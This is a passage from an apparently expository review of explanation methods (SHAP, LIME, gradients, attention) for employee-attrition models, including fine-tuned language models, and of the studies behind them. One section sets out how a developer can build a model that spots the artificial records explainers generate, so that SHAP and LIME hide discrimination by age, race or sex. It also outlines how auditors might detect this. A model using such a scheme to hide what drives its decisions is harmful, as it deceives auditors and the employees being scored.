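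This is good evidence that both methods usually find features that matter to the model. It is weaker evidence about the size of each contribution, and deletion tests are sometimes uninformative. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), deleting the top three features of an XGBoost model moved its predictions about as much as deleting 82. The model may have relied almost entirely on those three, in which case the test provides little evidence about the ranking of the rest.

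The direction of a feature's effect seems harder to get right. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models that fit the same data about equally well. SHAP and LIME identified the top features correctly in most cases, but neither fully captured which way the prediction moved when a feature changed. This matters in retention decisions because a manager needs to know whether moving an employee to another role would raise or lower the score.

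### Disagreement between methods

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree when the top features differed, when their order differed, or when a feature raised the score in one and lowered it in the other. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

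Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong. In the two-feature model, overtime's Shapley value is 25 points and the effect of removing overtime is 35 points, and both figures are correct. But an employer can justify relying on one method only if someone chose it for a stated purpose before seeing the results. Otherwise, the employer could run several methods and show the employee whichever list of reasons looks best.

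Agreement between explanations of different models can also mislead. In the same *Metamorphic Testing* study, LIME almost always gave the same top feature for every model fitted to a dataset, while SHAP gave different top features for some pairs of models. The study attributes LIME's result to its linear approximation, which tends to pick out one dominant feature and can therefore hide real differences between models.

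### Instability across runs

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so running either twice on the same employee can give different feature contributions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this on a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel repeatedly explained the predictions for the same 120 people, using 1,500 sampled groups of features for KernelSHAP and 5,000 altered copies for LIME. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described it as fairly robust to sampling noise.

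Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the forest. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For between 45% and 94%, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than nearly all of the random variation between runs. Part of this change is legitimate, because the forest received different ages. For example, with three bands of equal numbers of people, everyone from 44 to 90 became 67. The ranking of features barely changed, and the top three stayed the same.

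An employer could therefore trust a SHAP ranking more than the exact contributions, at least if this result holds for personnel data. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise. For other models, an analyst can reduce the noise by drawing larger samples, and can repeat the run and report the spread. If two features swap places from run to run, the explanation should not present either as the main reason.

### Models built to mislead

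A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial records that these methods create. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. Their system sent real records to a model that discriminated by race or sex, and artificial ones to a harmless model. LIME and KernelSHAP base their explanations mainly on a model's outputs for artificial records, so the explanations largely described the harmless model. They tested this on criminal-justice and credit data and found LIME easier to fool than SHAP.

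An employer could in principle do the same with age. The system would score real employees by age and artificial ones by overtime, and the explanations would attribute the scores to overtime. This takes deliberate effort, so it is no reason to suspect an ordinary forest, but it is a reason not to rely on explanations from a vendor that keeps its model secret. An auditor who can see the whole system could look for the detector that separates real employees from artificial ones. An auditor who can't could compare the scores of real employees who differ in age but are otherwise similar, since the detector would classify them as real and the system would still score them by age.

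Cruder methods may also make SHAP's explanations misleading. Patel describes earlier research by Hwang and colleagues, who showed that regrouping a feature such as age can shift SHAP's importance scores even when the trained model stays the same. They warned that someone could use this to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

### Limits that more computation cannot remove

Other criticisms apply even when the contributions are computed exactly and the model was not built to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the prediction and whose results for a sum of two models are the sum of the results for each. It proves that if the model can take sufficiently flexible shapes, such a method can do no better than random guessing at showing how the prediction would respond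 to a small change in a feature.

For example, suppose two models use only tenure. Both predict a 52% risk at two years and an average of 30% across the workforce, so the SHAP value for someone with two years' tenure is +22 points in both. At three years, the risk falls to 45% in the first model but rises to 60% in the second. The SHAP value depends on the score at two years and the average, so it doesn't show whether risk rises or falls with longer tenure.

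The theorem shows that SHAP can fail in this way, but not how often. It does not apply to the invented logistic model, where each extra year always lowers the score. SHAP did identify useful changes in the loan experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, but that experiment also used a logistic regression, and it moved each feature to the average, which is the same comparison that an interventional SHAP value makes in a linear model. The result is therefore weak evidence about how SHAP performs on forests. The mixed results on direction in *Metamorphic Testing* suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again.

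In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to how Shapley values rank features. They constructed small classifiers in which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction, whatever the values of the others.

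A hypothetical attrition model can show the same fault. It gives everyone who works overtime a score of 35%, whatever their satisfaction. People without overtime score 40% if their satisfaction is low and 20% if it is not. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 32.5%. For an employee with overtime and low satisfaction, the Shapley value is zero for overtime and +2.5 points for low satisfaction. Yet overtime alone determines this employee's score, and raising their satisfaction would not change it.

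The Shapley value is arguably correct by its own definition, since it averages over cases in which overtime is unknown, and satisfaction does matter in those cases. But an employee who reads that low satisfaction raised their score will probably assume that higher satisfaction would have lowered it, which is false here. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva try to fix the problem by keeping Shapley's formula but changing how they compute v(S). They report that this avoids the known cases of misranking.

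### Use in attrition studies

Recent attrition studies often publish SHAP charts, but a chart doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami used SHAP on their XGBoost and LightGBM models and found that marital status, job level and work-life balance had the most influence. Their neural network relied on similar features. They took this as a sign that the tree models are useful for decisions about staff, but did not test the attributions by changing those features. Agreement between models trained on the same records is weak evidence that the attributions are faithful, because one attribution method can make the same mistake on each model.

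Tanyıldızı Baydili and Tasci (2025), in *Predicting Employee Attrition*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on the IBM table and applied SHAP to it. Job satisfaction, age and years with the current manager ranked highest. They also tested statistically whether the top features differ on average between leavers and stayers in the data, but a feature could differ sharply between the two groups even if the model did not use it. They added computer-generated leavers before setting aside the test records, so some of the predictions they explained were for synthetic employees, generated by a program trained on IBM's own fictional ones.

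They nevertheless present the results as guidance for managers to act on. Without any new data, they could have run a deletion test like the one in the freight study, replacing the top three features with typical values, doing the same with three random features, and comparing how far the scores moved.

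## How a fine-tuned language model predicts attrition

A language model continues text, so a developer who wants an attrition forecast sets up the input so that the next word should be "yes" or "no".

### From a record to a probability

The first step is serialisation. *BoostLLM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns each row of a table into sentences of the form "The [column] is [value]" and adds a question. The example employee's record would become "The overtime is yes. The years at company is 2. The job satisfaction is 1. Will this employee leave? Answer yes or no."

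The wording can affect the prediction. A boosted tree works just as well if someone renames the overtime column "x17", but a language model uses what it learned about the word "overtime" from other writing. It could also misread "job satisfaction is 1", because "number one" usually means the best. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2 on US survey records of people's careers, rewritten to resemble résumés. Its forecasts of people's next occupations became substantially worse when the researchers replaced the job titles with numeric codes.

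The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In the smaller Llama-2 that Athey and colleagues used, each list has 4,096 entries. The model has roughly 7 billion weights, which are numbers it learned in training, and uses them to repeatedly transform these lists and pass information between tokens. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

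Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Developers pair each past employee's text Tᵢ with the true answer yᵢ and minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | Tᵢ)

where n is the number of employees. If someone left and the model gives "yes" a probability of 20%, that record adds 1.61 to the sum. At 60% it would add only 0.51. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect L, moves the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Logistic regression usually minimises the same quantity, but with a few dozen coefficients instead of billions of weights.

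Many developers save computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small addition called an adapter. LoRA, a common type, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

An employee's risk of leaving can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "yes" and "no". Letting the model write its answer is simpler, but employees with a 51% and a 99% chance of leaving would both get "yes", so the employer could not rank them. If the model assigns 42% to "yes", 28% to "no" and 30% to all other tokens, the risk is 42 divided by the sum of 42 and 28, or 60%. For answers of several tokens, Wang and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities so that longer answers are not penalised for their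 length.

These probabilities may not be calibrated. Athey and colleagues checked theirs by sorting people into ten groups by predicted chance of changing occupation and comparing each group's predicted rate with its actual rate. The fine-tuned Llama-2 was better calibrated than CAREER, a model designed for career data, even though its training included no calibration step. But about 40% of their records showed a change of occupation. Resignations within a few months are much rarer, so an employer would have to check calibration again on its own staff.

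### What an employer can inspect

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights. The employer uploads training examples and receives an identifier for the fine-tuned model. It can then send the model records, read the answers, and edit a record to see whether the answer changes. Some providers also let the employer see token probabilities, but it normally cannot see the model's internal activity. If the provider retires the model, nobody can rerun a disputed prediction.

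An employer can download the weights of an open-weight model and then read the probability of any token, record the model's internal activity, and keep an exact copy of the model that scored each employee. Athey and colleagues used open-weight models for most of their tests because they needed the probability of every possible job title. They paid an outside company to run the fine-tuning, so an employer can fine-tune an open-weight model without owning the hardware.

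An employer with access to all of a language model's weights would still not find a coefficient for overtime or pay. In the invented logistic model, the number 1.4 multiplies only overtime. In a language model, each layer applies the same weights to every token, so the weights that process "overtime" also process "salary" and "the". If fine-tuning changes a weight to improve predictions about overtime, it can also change how the model handles pay. The word "overtime" does have its own starting list of numbers, but these represent the word, not its effect on the prediction, which comes from the whole computation and can depend on everything else in the record. People can inspect the weights of an open-weight model, but the model still isn't transparent because nobody could follow the billions of multiplications behind a prediction.

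### The GPT-3.5 study

In November 2024, Ma and colleagues compared a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with seven conventional classifiers on the IBM data. They used 1,176 records for training and 294 for testing. Each training example for GPT-3.5 combined an instruction to predict turnover, the employee's information and the correct result.

They scored the models on precision, recall and F1. For leavers, precision is the share of predicted leavers who actually left, and recall is the share of actual leavers whom the model caught. F1 combines the two:

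F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.92. The best conventional classifier, a support vector machine, which separates leavers from stayers with a boundary, had 0.82.

Ma and colleagues also claim that GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret than the other models because it identifies "subtle linguistic cues and recurring themes", but their study provides no evidence for this. The IBM data contains nothing that employees wrote, and its only words are column names and category labels such as job titles. The model's output was a yes or no, the study tested no explanations, and its conclusion leaves interpretability to future work.

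The accuracy result also needs checking. Ma and colleagues label their scores as weighted averages, which means computing each score separately for stayers and leavers and then weighting by group size. Their training set had 986 stayers and 190 leavers, which leaves 247 and 47 for the test set. A program that always answered "stays" would get a weighted F1 of 0.77 and a weighted recall, which equals plain accuracy, of 0.84. The support vector machine's weighted recall was 0.83, so it made slightly more errors than that program would.

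GPT-3.5's row lists a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94. If these were weighted averages, the model would have made 17 to 19 errors, and weighted precision would have been at least about 0.93 no matter how those errors were divided between missed leavers and false alarms. The two figures therefore can't both be weighted averages on this test set.

At least two other calculations would produce it. One is a macro average, which gives stayers and leavers equal weight. The other is the score for stayers alone, which standard software prints on its own line. The table shows error counts that would match the published figures to two decimals:

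| Model | Leavers caught (of 47) | False alarms (of 247) | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, if the row is a macro average | 43 | 9 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5, if the row covers stayers only | 24 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine, if its row is a weighted average | 16 | 19 | 0.82 |
| Always answering "stays" | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

GPT-3.5 outperforms the support vector machine under either reading of the mislabelled row. But under one reading it identifies nine in ten leavers, and under the other it identifies half. The row could also contain a typing error or come from a different test set.

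The way Ma and colleagues prepared the data may have weakened the conventional models. They replaced four satisfaction ratings with their average, so high scores on the others could hide a low score for job satisfaction. They also added artificial leavers to the conventional models' training data until there were as many leavers as stayers, which encourages a model to predict too many departures. They do not say whether GPT-3.5 received the original records or the altered ones.

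A later study of the IBM data, *Leakage-Aware LLM Augmentation for Attrition Prediction* (2025), got better results from conventional methods. Its best model, an automatically built combination of trees and neural networks, correctly identified 30 of 66 leavers and wrongly flagged 7 of 375 stayers. That works out to a weighted F1 of 0.89, between the two readings of GPT-3.5's row, though the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. The study used a language model only to write artificial records of leavers for training, and adding these made no detectable difference to AUC.

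GPT-3.5 may also have had an unfair advantage. The IBM file had been public for years, so the model's original training text could have included the test records and their outcomes. Ma and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### Newer comparisons with boosted trees

Results on other tables make a large advantage for plain fine-tuning look unlikely. Wang and colleagues tested four open-weight language models on nine datasets, including ones on bank customers, credit and heart disease, but none on employees. They measured average precision, which rewards a model for ranking true cases above false ones and has a maximum of 100:

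| Training examples | XGBoost | Plain fine-tuning | BoostLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.9 | 60.4 to 62.1 | 60.8 to 64.1 |
| 64 | 75.4 | 70.1 to 71.9 | 75.4 to 77.0 |
| 512 | 83.0 | 77.3 to 78.4 | 82.3 to 83.5 |

The ranges cover the four language models. Plain fine-tuning beat XGBoost only when there were very few examples, presumably because pretraining gives a language model some information about what the columns mean. It did worse than XGBoost with 64 examples, and still did worse on the six smaller datasets when it used all the available data. These results would favour XGBoost with the 1,176 training records that Ma and colleagues had. Two medical studies cited in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) also found that conventional models beat language models on structured data.

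Wang and colleagues' own method, BoostLLM, roughly matched XGBoost. It trains a series of adapters, each correcting the errors of those before it, and gives the language model XGBoost's decision rules in words. Its predictions are harder to explain because an explanation would have to cover several adapters and XGBoost's trees.

On career data, Athey and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama-2 predicted whether people would change occupation slightly better than CAREER did, with an AUC of 0.781 against 0.776. A simple table of how often people move between occupations scored 0.639, and Llama-2 without fine-tuning scored 0.708. The study is useful because it covers real people, but the researchers did not test boosted trees on this task. Changing occupation also differs from leaving an employer, since a nurse who moves to another hospital changes employer but not occupation.

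Boosted trees now have stronger competition from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes in an employer's past records with a new employee's record and produces a score, usually without any change to its weights. It does not write reasons as a language model can, but its inputs are named columns, so KernelSHAP can explain its scores.

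*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of these models with eight conventional ones on 142 datasets. A tabular foundation model was clearly best on half of the datasets and tied with the best conventional model on another fifth. The foundation models did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and when predicting for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. An employer would face the same problem if it trained a model on data from some sites and used it at a new one. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops such models, though they did report these weaknesses.

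Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer model that ranks first on the benchmark by Erickson and colleagues. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, it also matches the best conventional models at predicting outcomes for new groups and later periods. Similar models have also performed well on related business problems. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the earlier TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Churn Prediction* found that tabular foundation models also beat boosted trees at predicting which customers would leave a business.

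The choice of model may matter less on personnel data, as it did for the data scientists' job changes. *AI-Driven Employee Turnover Warning for Talent-Retention Decision Support* (2026) compared 22 classifiers with its own combination of boosted trees at predicting who would resign within 90 days, using real monthly records from finance and tax education. None of the 278 test employees appeared in the training data. The combination identified 18 of the 24 employees who resigned, but three-quarters of its warnings were false. None of the tuned classifiers differed reliably from it in average precision. The test included only 24 departures, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and many employers will have no more departures to test on.

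An employer therefore has little reason to expect a fine-tuned language model to be more accurate than boosted trees or a tabular foundation model on ordinary tables of employee features. The case for a language model is stronger when the records include written text.

### Adding what employees write

Survey comments, workplace reviews and managers' notes can contain facts that aren't in any column. Suppose the example employee wrote in a survey, "My partner has a new job in another city and we are looking at houses there." This would probably be a better sign of resignation risk than overtime or tenure, and it would suggest a different response, such as offering remote work.

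*Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text* (2025) describes two main ways to use such text. A developer can serialise the whole record, including the comment, and give it to a language model, which works well when the record is mostly text or there are few training examples. Or the developer can convert the comment into an embedding (a list of numbers) and add those numbers to the table as extra columns for a conventional classifier or a tabular foundation model.

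The conversion affects what an explanation can show. *Beyond IID* compared embeddings from a language model with TF-IDF, an older method that counts words or fragments of words and gives more weight to rare ones. The embeddings usually gave better predictions for short text, but TF-IDF usually did better when entries averaged more than 50 characters, as most survey comments would. Plain TF-IDF gives each word its own column, so SHAP could show that the word "houses" raised the score. The embeddings in the study had 32 columns with no individual meaning, so a manager would learn nothing from a SHAP value for column 17. An analyst could add up the SHAP values for all 32 columns to show how much the comment affected the score, but not which part of the comment was responsible.

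With a language model, an analyst can delete the comment and see how much the probability changes. Identifying which words were responsible is harder, because the meaning of each word depends on the others. If the employee had written "I am not looking for another job", deleting "not" would reverse the meaning of the sentence. Deleting the whole sentence is a fairer test, but the analyst then has to decide how finely to divide the text, and different divisions can give different explanations.

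Text can also reveal the outcome, as when a manager's note mentions arranging a farewell lunch. Such notes would make almost any model look accurate, so developers need to exclude everything written after the forecast date. Comments may also mention pregnancy, illness or union activity, and a model can use this information even if the employer has removed those columns from the table. An explanation that reports only "survey comment: +12 points" would hide this use from the manager and the employee.

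## Measuring which inputs move a language model's prediction

An analyst can change the overtime value in a record and see how much the predicted risk changes, even though a fine-tuned language model has no coefficient for overtime. SHAP does this systematically, and it needs only a function that takes feature values and returns a number. For a language model, that function writes the values as text, runs the model, and reads the predicted risk from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

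### SHAP on a serialised record

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the example employee a 60% risk of leaving. The analyst picks a colleague as the baseline, someone with no overtime, nine years at the company and a satisfaction rating of 3. The software turns the colleague's record into the employee's one feature at a time, and has the model score the new text at each step:

| Record | Predicted risk | Change |
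|---|---|---|
| Colleague's record | 12% | |
| Overtime changed to "yes" | 20% | +8 |
| Years at the company changed to 2 | 31% | +11 |
| Satisfaction changed to 1 | 60% | +29 |

The software repeats this with several orders and colleagues, then averages the changes for each feature to estimate the interventional SHAP values described earlier.

Each pass takes one query for the baseline and one for each feature. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, estimate the total as

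calls per person ≈ permutations × (features + 1) × background samples

A permutation is one order for changing the features, and a background sample is one baseline record. With 24 features, 4 permutations and 5 background samples, the formula gives 500 calls per employee. Explaining the predictions for all 294 employees in Ma and colleagues' test set would take 147,000 calls. The total may be closer to 282,000, because AlMarri and colleagues also write that the software makes about two evaluations per feature in each permutation.

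Cost is now a weak reason to skip routine audits, although AlMarri and colleagues saw the number of calls as an obstacle. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, paid $68 per million decisions to check records for anomalies with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At that price, 282,000 calls would cost about $19. A fine-tuned model may cost more, and Zhang and colleagues saved money by putting 15 records in each request.

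If a hosted model returns only a written "yes" or "no", the analyst has to send each record many times and count the answers. With 100 repeats, an estimate near 50% would have a standard error of 5 points, and explaining one employee's prediction would take 50,000 calls instead of 500.

When the model's answers vary randomly, the contributions may also no longer add up to the prediction. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, trace this to how the Shapley calculation adds the score of each partly changed record in one place and subtracts it in another. If the model answers differently the second time, the two scores do not cancel. Storing and reusing the first answer makes the contributions add up again, but the explanation then reflects that answer even if it is unrepresentative.

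### Leaving fields out of a fine-tuned model

A language model can also score a record with a field missing, so the analyst does not have to fill it with another employee's value. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) took this approach with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether patients had heart disease. The method deletes whole fields, such as "age:50", and records the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

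Deleting fields in the order of these rankings, most important first, lowered the probability of the model's original answer faster than deleting fields at random, so the method does find fields that matter to the model. It also lowered the probability faster than following the SHAP ranking of an XGBoost model. An employer therefore shouldn't use a boosted tree's SHAP values to explain a language model, even if both predict the same outcome. On the income data, the two models' rankings correlated at about 0.65. The language model relied more on occupation and education, and XGBoost more on exact numbers such as weekly hours.

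This evidence is useful because the model was fine-tuned, but it comes from one model and two small sets of features. The test also removes information in the same way as the method, which may make the method look better than it is. A fine-tuned model has usually been trained only on complete records, so its predictions on incomplete ones may be erratic.

Like a forest's importance scores, TabSHAP scores don't show whether a field raises or lowers the risk. They measure how far the answer probabilities move, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is positive in either case. Chaudhary and colleagues then subtract the lowest score from all the others, so the least important field always gets zero. An analyst who needs the direction could still delete whole fields but record the change in the risk instead.

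### Attribution to tokens

Some methods score individual tokens instead of features. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from a prompt, has the model respond again, and uses TF-IDF to compare the new response's wording with the original's. A token scores highly if responses resemble the original more when the token is kept than when it is deleted. The method works on hosted models because it needs only their written responses.

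Measuring an input's influence by deleting it works poorly for a yes-or-no prediction. If deleting the overtime field cuts the risk from 99% to 51%, the answer is still "yes", so the method registers no change. Deleting single tokens can also corrupt a record. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that removing part of "Age: 50" could leave "Age: 0".

The evidence for TokenSHAP is also thin. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method rated them below the real words. The average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.017 for a baseline that assigned importance at random. Random scores should show almost no gap, so some of TokenSHAP's gap may be an artefact of the test.

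Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, divides credit for a model's choice among all parts of the prompt. Four open-weight models chose between pairs of flights that differed in price and travel time. Prices and times typically received between 9% and 38% of the credit, depending on the model, and the rest went to the wording, instructions and line breaks. In one case, the most influential item was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B". A later revision of this working paper covers newer models.

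The models' answers did depend on the prices. When one flight was clearly better, they gave it a probability above 0.9. In one question that Mohammadi examined closely, removing a single price or travel time changed the answer several times as much as its Shapley value suggested. The Shapley value is lower because it averages over prompts with most of their words missing, in which "$200" means little. Shapley values also depend on how the text is divided. For one model, the share credited to prices and times rose from 19% to 65% when Mohammadi treated all the other words as a single unit.

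Word-level scores for an employee's record would divide credit between facts about the employee and the instruction "Answer yes or no", which is the same for everyone. SHAP on whole features keeps the instruction fixed and divides among the features only the difference between this employee's prediction and the baseline prediction. That is closer to what a manager or employee wants to know. Scores for words or phrases are more useful for finding which part of a survey comment moved the prediction.

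### Gradients and attention weights

An employer that has the model's weights can also use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each number representing a token changes. A simple method, input × gradient, multiplies each number by its gradient. Integrated gradients instead follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way. As *AGOP-IxG* (2026) sets it out, the contribution of the number xⱼ to the score s is

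(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂s/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The analyst then adds up the contributions of all the numbers that represent a token. *AGOP-IxG* approximates the integral with 50 steps, so the method can be much cheaper than 500 calls. Its contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, apart from a small approximation error.

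No text lies halfway between "overtime is no" and "overtime is yes", so gradients partly describe how the model responds to inputs it never receives.

Attention weights, which also require access to the model's internals, set how much information each token takes from earlier ones. A high weight on "overtime" does not show that overtime drove the prediction, because later layers may make little use of that information. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights were only weakly correlated with other measures of importance in recurrent networks, an older design, but more strongly correlated in other networks. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and not a safe guide.

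Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested gradients and attention on seven newer language models and four English text datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained, then did the same with 50 random selections of the same size. Gradients did worse than random selection more often than they did better in 14 of 28 tests, and attention did so in 4 of 28.

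The result also depended on how the other tokens were removed. When one Llama model judged whether one sentence followed from another, its attention ranking beat random selections 86% of the time if the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% of the time if they were replaced with tokens from other examples. These tests used ordinary prose, so the failure rates may differ for employee records. The results are still a good reason to compare a heat map of attention or gradients with random tokens on the same model before showing it to anyone.

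### Feature order, wording and format

Rearranging the columns of the input may change a language model's prediction, but not a decision tree's. Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on 3,481 rows from ten datasets, without fine-tuning them on those tables. Changing the order of the columns altered 15% to 23% of the predicted classes, and changing the format, for example from a list to sentences, altered 12% to 21%. For every model, about a third or more of the predictions changed under at least one of six rewrites that kept all the information. Sending the same text again changed only 2% to 9% of the open-weight models' predictions.

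A model's overall performance can stay the same while its predictions for individual employees change. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, overall performance changed by less than a point for some models, because the changed predictions corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Earlier studies that found little effect from column order or table format measured overall performance, so they don't rule out changes in individual predictions. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) reported only a slight loss of performance when it shuffled the columns for a language model fine-tuned on many tables. *TabLLM* (2022) found that the choice of serialisation mattered little once there were enough training examples. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025), GPT-5 performed about equally well with three table formats, though a DeepSeek model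 did better with one of them.

Fine-tuning appears to reduce some of this sensitivity. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 4,000 invented records with ten numerical features. Renaming the features changed its average error by about 2%, compared with up to 82% for a version that had only ten examples in its prompt. Changing the format still changed the fine-tuned model's error by up to 24%. Reordering the columns or records changed a random forest's error by at most 0.15%, no more than retraining it with a different random seed.

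Retraining can also change a language model's predictions. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) describes how models fine-tuned with different random seeds can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person.

SHAP does not show the effect of feature order or wording, because it keeps both fixed while it changes the feature values. Suppose the example employee scores 52% when overtime comes first in the record and 47% when it comes last. With a 50% cut-off, the order of the columns determines whether the employee is flagged, but neither explanation attributes any of the score to order.

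An analyst can repeat the SHAP calculation with several orders and wordings and report how much each contribution varies. Another option, used in Mohammadi's study, is to include rewordings in the calculation alongside a real change and compare the credit they receive. For two of the four models, ten small edits to the wording and layout together received more credit than a $150 price change did on half of the flight questions. An employer could compare ten such edits with a change in overtime, using 2,048 queries per employee.

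Reviewers can also use the predicted probability to choose which employees to check first, starting with those whose scores are near the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' tests included four models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. For each of these models, no more than about 3% of the most confident quarter of row predictions changed under any rewrite of the table.

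### Comparing SHAP values with LightGBM and with stated directions

Researchers can use SHAP values to check whether a language model relies on the same features as a conventional classifier, and whether it can correctly describe how it uses them. AlMarri and colleagues examined both questions in two studies of financial data. In both, they used the language models without fine-tuning or examples and calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per dataset.

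The first study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, appeared in October 2025 and used about 396,000 loans. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, estimated each borrower's chance of repaying. Their AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.67, against 0.73 for LightGBM. All four models relied on the loan's grade or sub-grade, the borrower's income and the interest rate, but in different proportions.

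A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in all three language models but raised it in LightGBM. This does not prove that either kind of model is wrong. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so the rate overlaps with the loan's grade and its effect can have an unexpected sign, as tenure's did in the invented logistic model.

The researchers also prompted the language models to label the effect of particular features on repayment as positive, negative or neutral. All three models labeled a high debt-to-income ratio as negative. However, Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment.

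The December study made this comparison systematically, with four language models of 3 to 9 billion weights and three tasks: predicting bankruptcy among 7,027 Polish companies, repayment of 79,206 loans from the same source as before, and licence expiry among 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong. The licence task is the closest to attrition, and its features include tenure and the number of past employers. Of the employees, 2.1% did not have their licence renewed within the next month.

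For each numerical feature, the researchers checked whether SHAP values tended to rise or fall as the feature increased, and called the effect neutral if the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1. They then compared this with the direction that the model stated, with and without a request for a reason. The match rates below are averages over the three tasks:

| Model | AUC on licence expiry | Match with SHAP, no reason requested | Match with SHAP, reason requested |
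|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.60 | 50% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.44 | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.57 | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.43 | 25% | 29% |

Guessing among three options would give about 33%. Each model was tested on only 47 features in total, so Gemma's results are probably better than chance, while Mistral's and Qwen's are not clearly different from it. The language models' SHAP directions matched LightGBM's for 55% of features on bankruptcy, 60% on loans and 58% on licences, compared with roughly 50% by chance.

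AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models could not identify how features affected their own predictions. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the researchers gave each model the name of a feature and asked what impact it would have on the task, rather than asking it to explain a particular prediction. A model could answer from general knowledge about companies or borrowers and still use the feature differently when scoring a case.

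The question was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" outcome was going bankrupt, so a model that called high profits "positive" might have meant that they were good for the company. Agreement with SHAP was higher on loans, where the positive outcome was repayment. When the researchers asked for reasons, the four models together matched SHAP on 52% of loan features and 36% of bankruptcy features. Misunderstanding the question may explain some of the mismatches, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

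SHAP is also a disputed benchmark. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, LIME's top-ranked feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Because the test uses a single correlation, it can also miss a curved effect, such as high risk at both short and long tenure, and classify an important feature as neutral.

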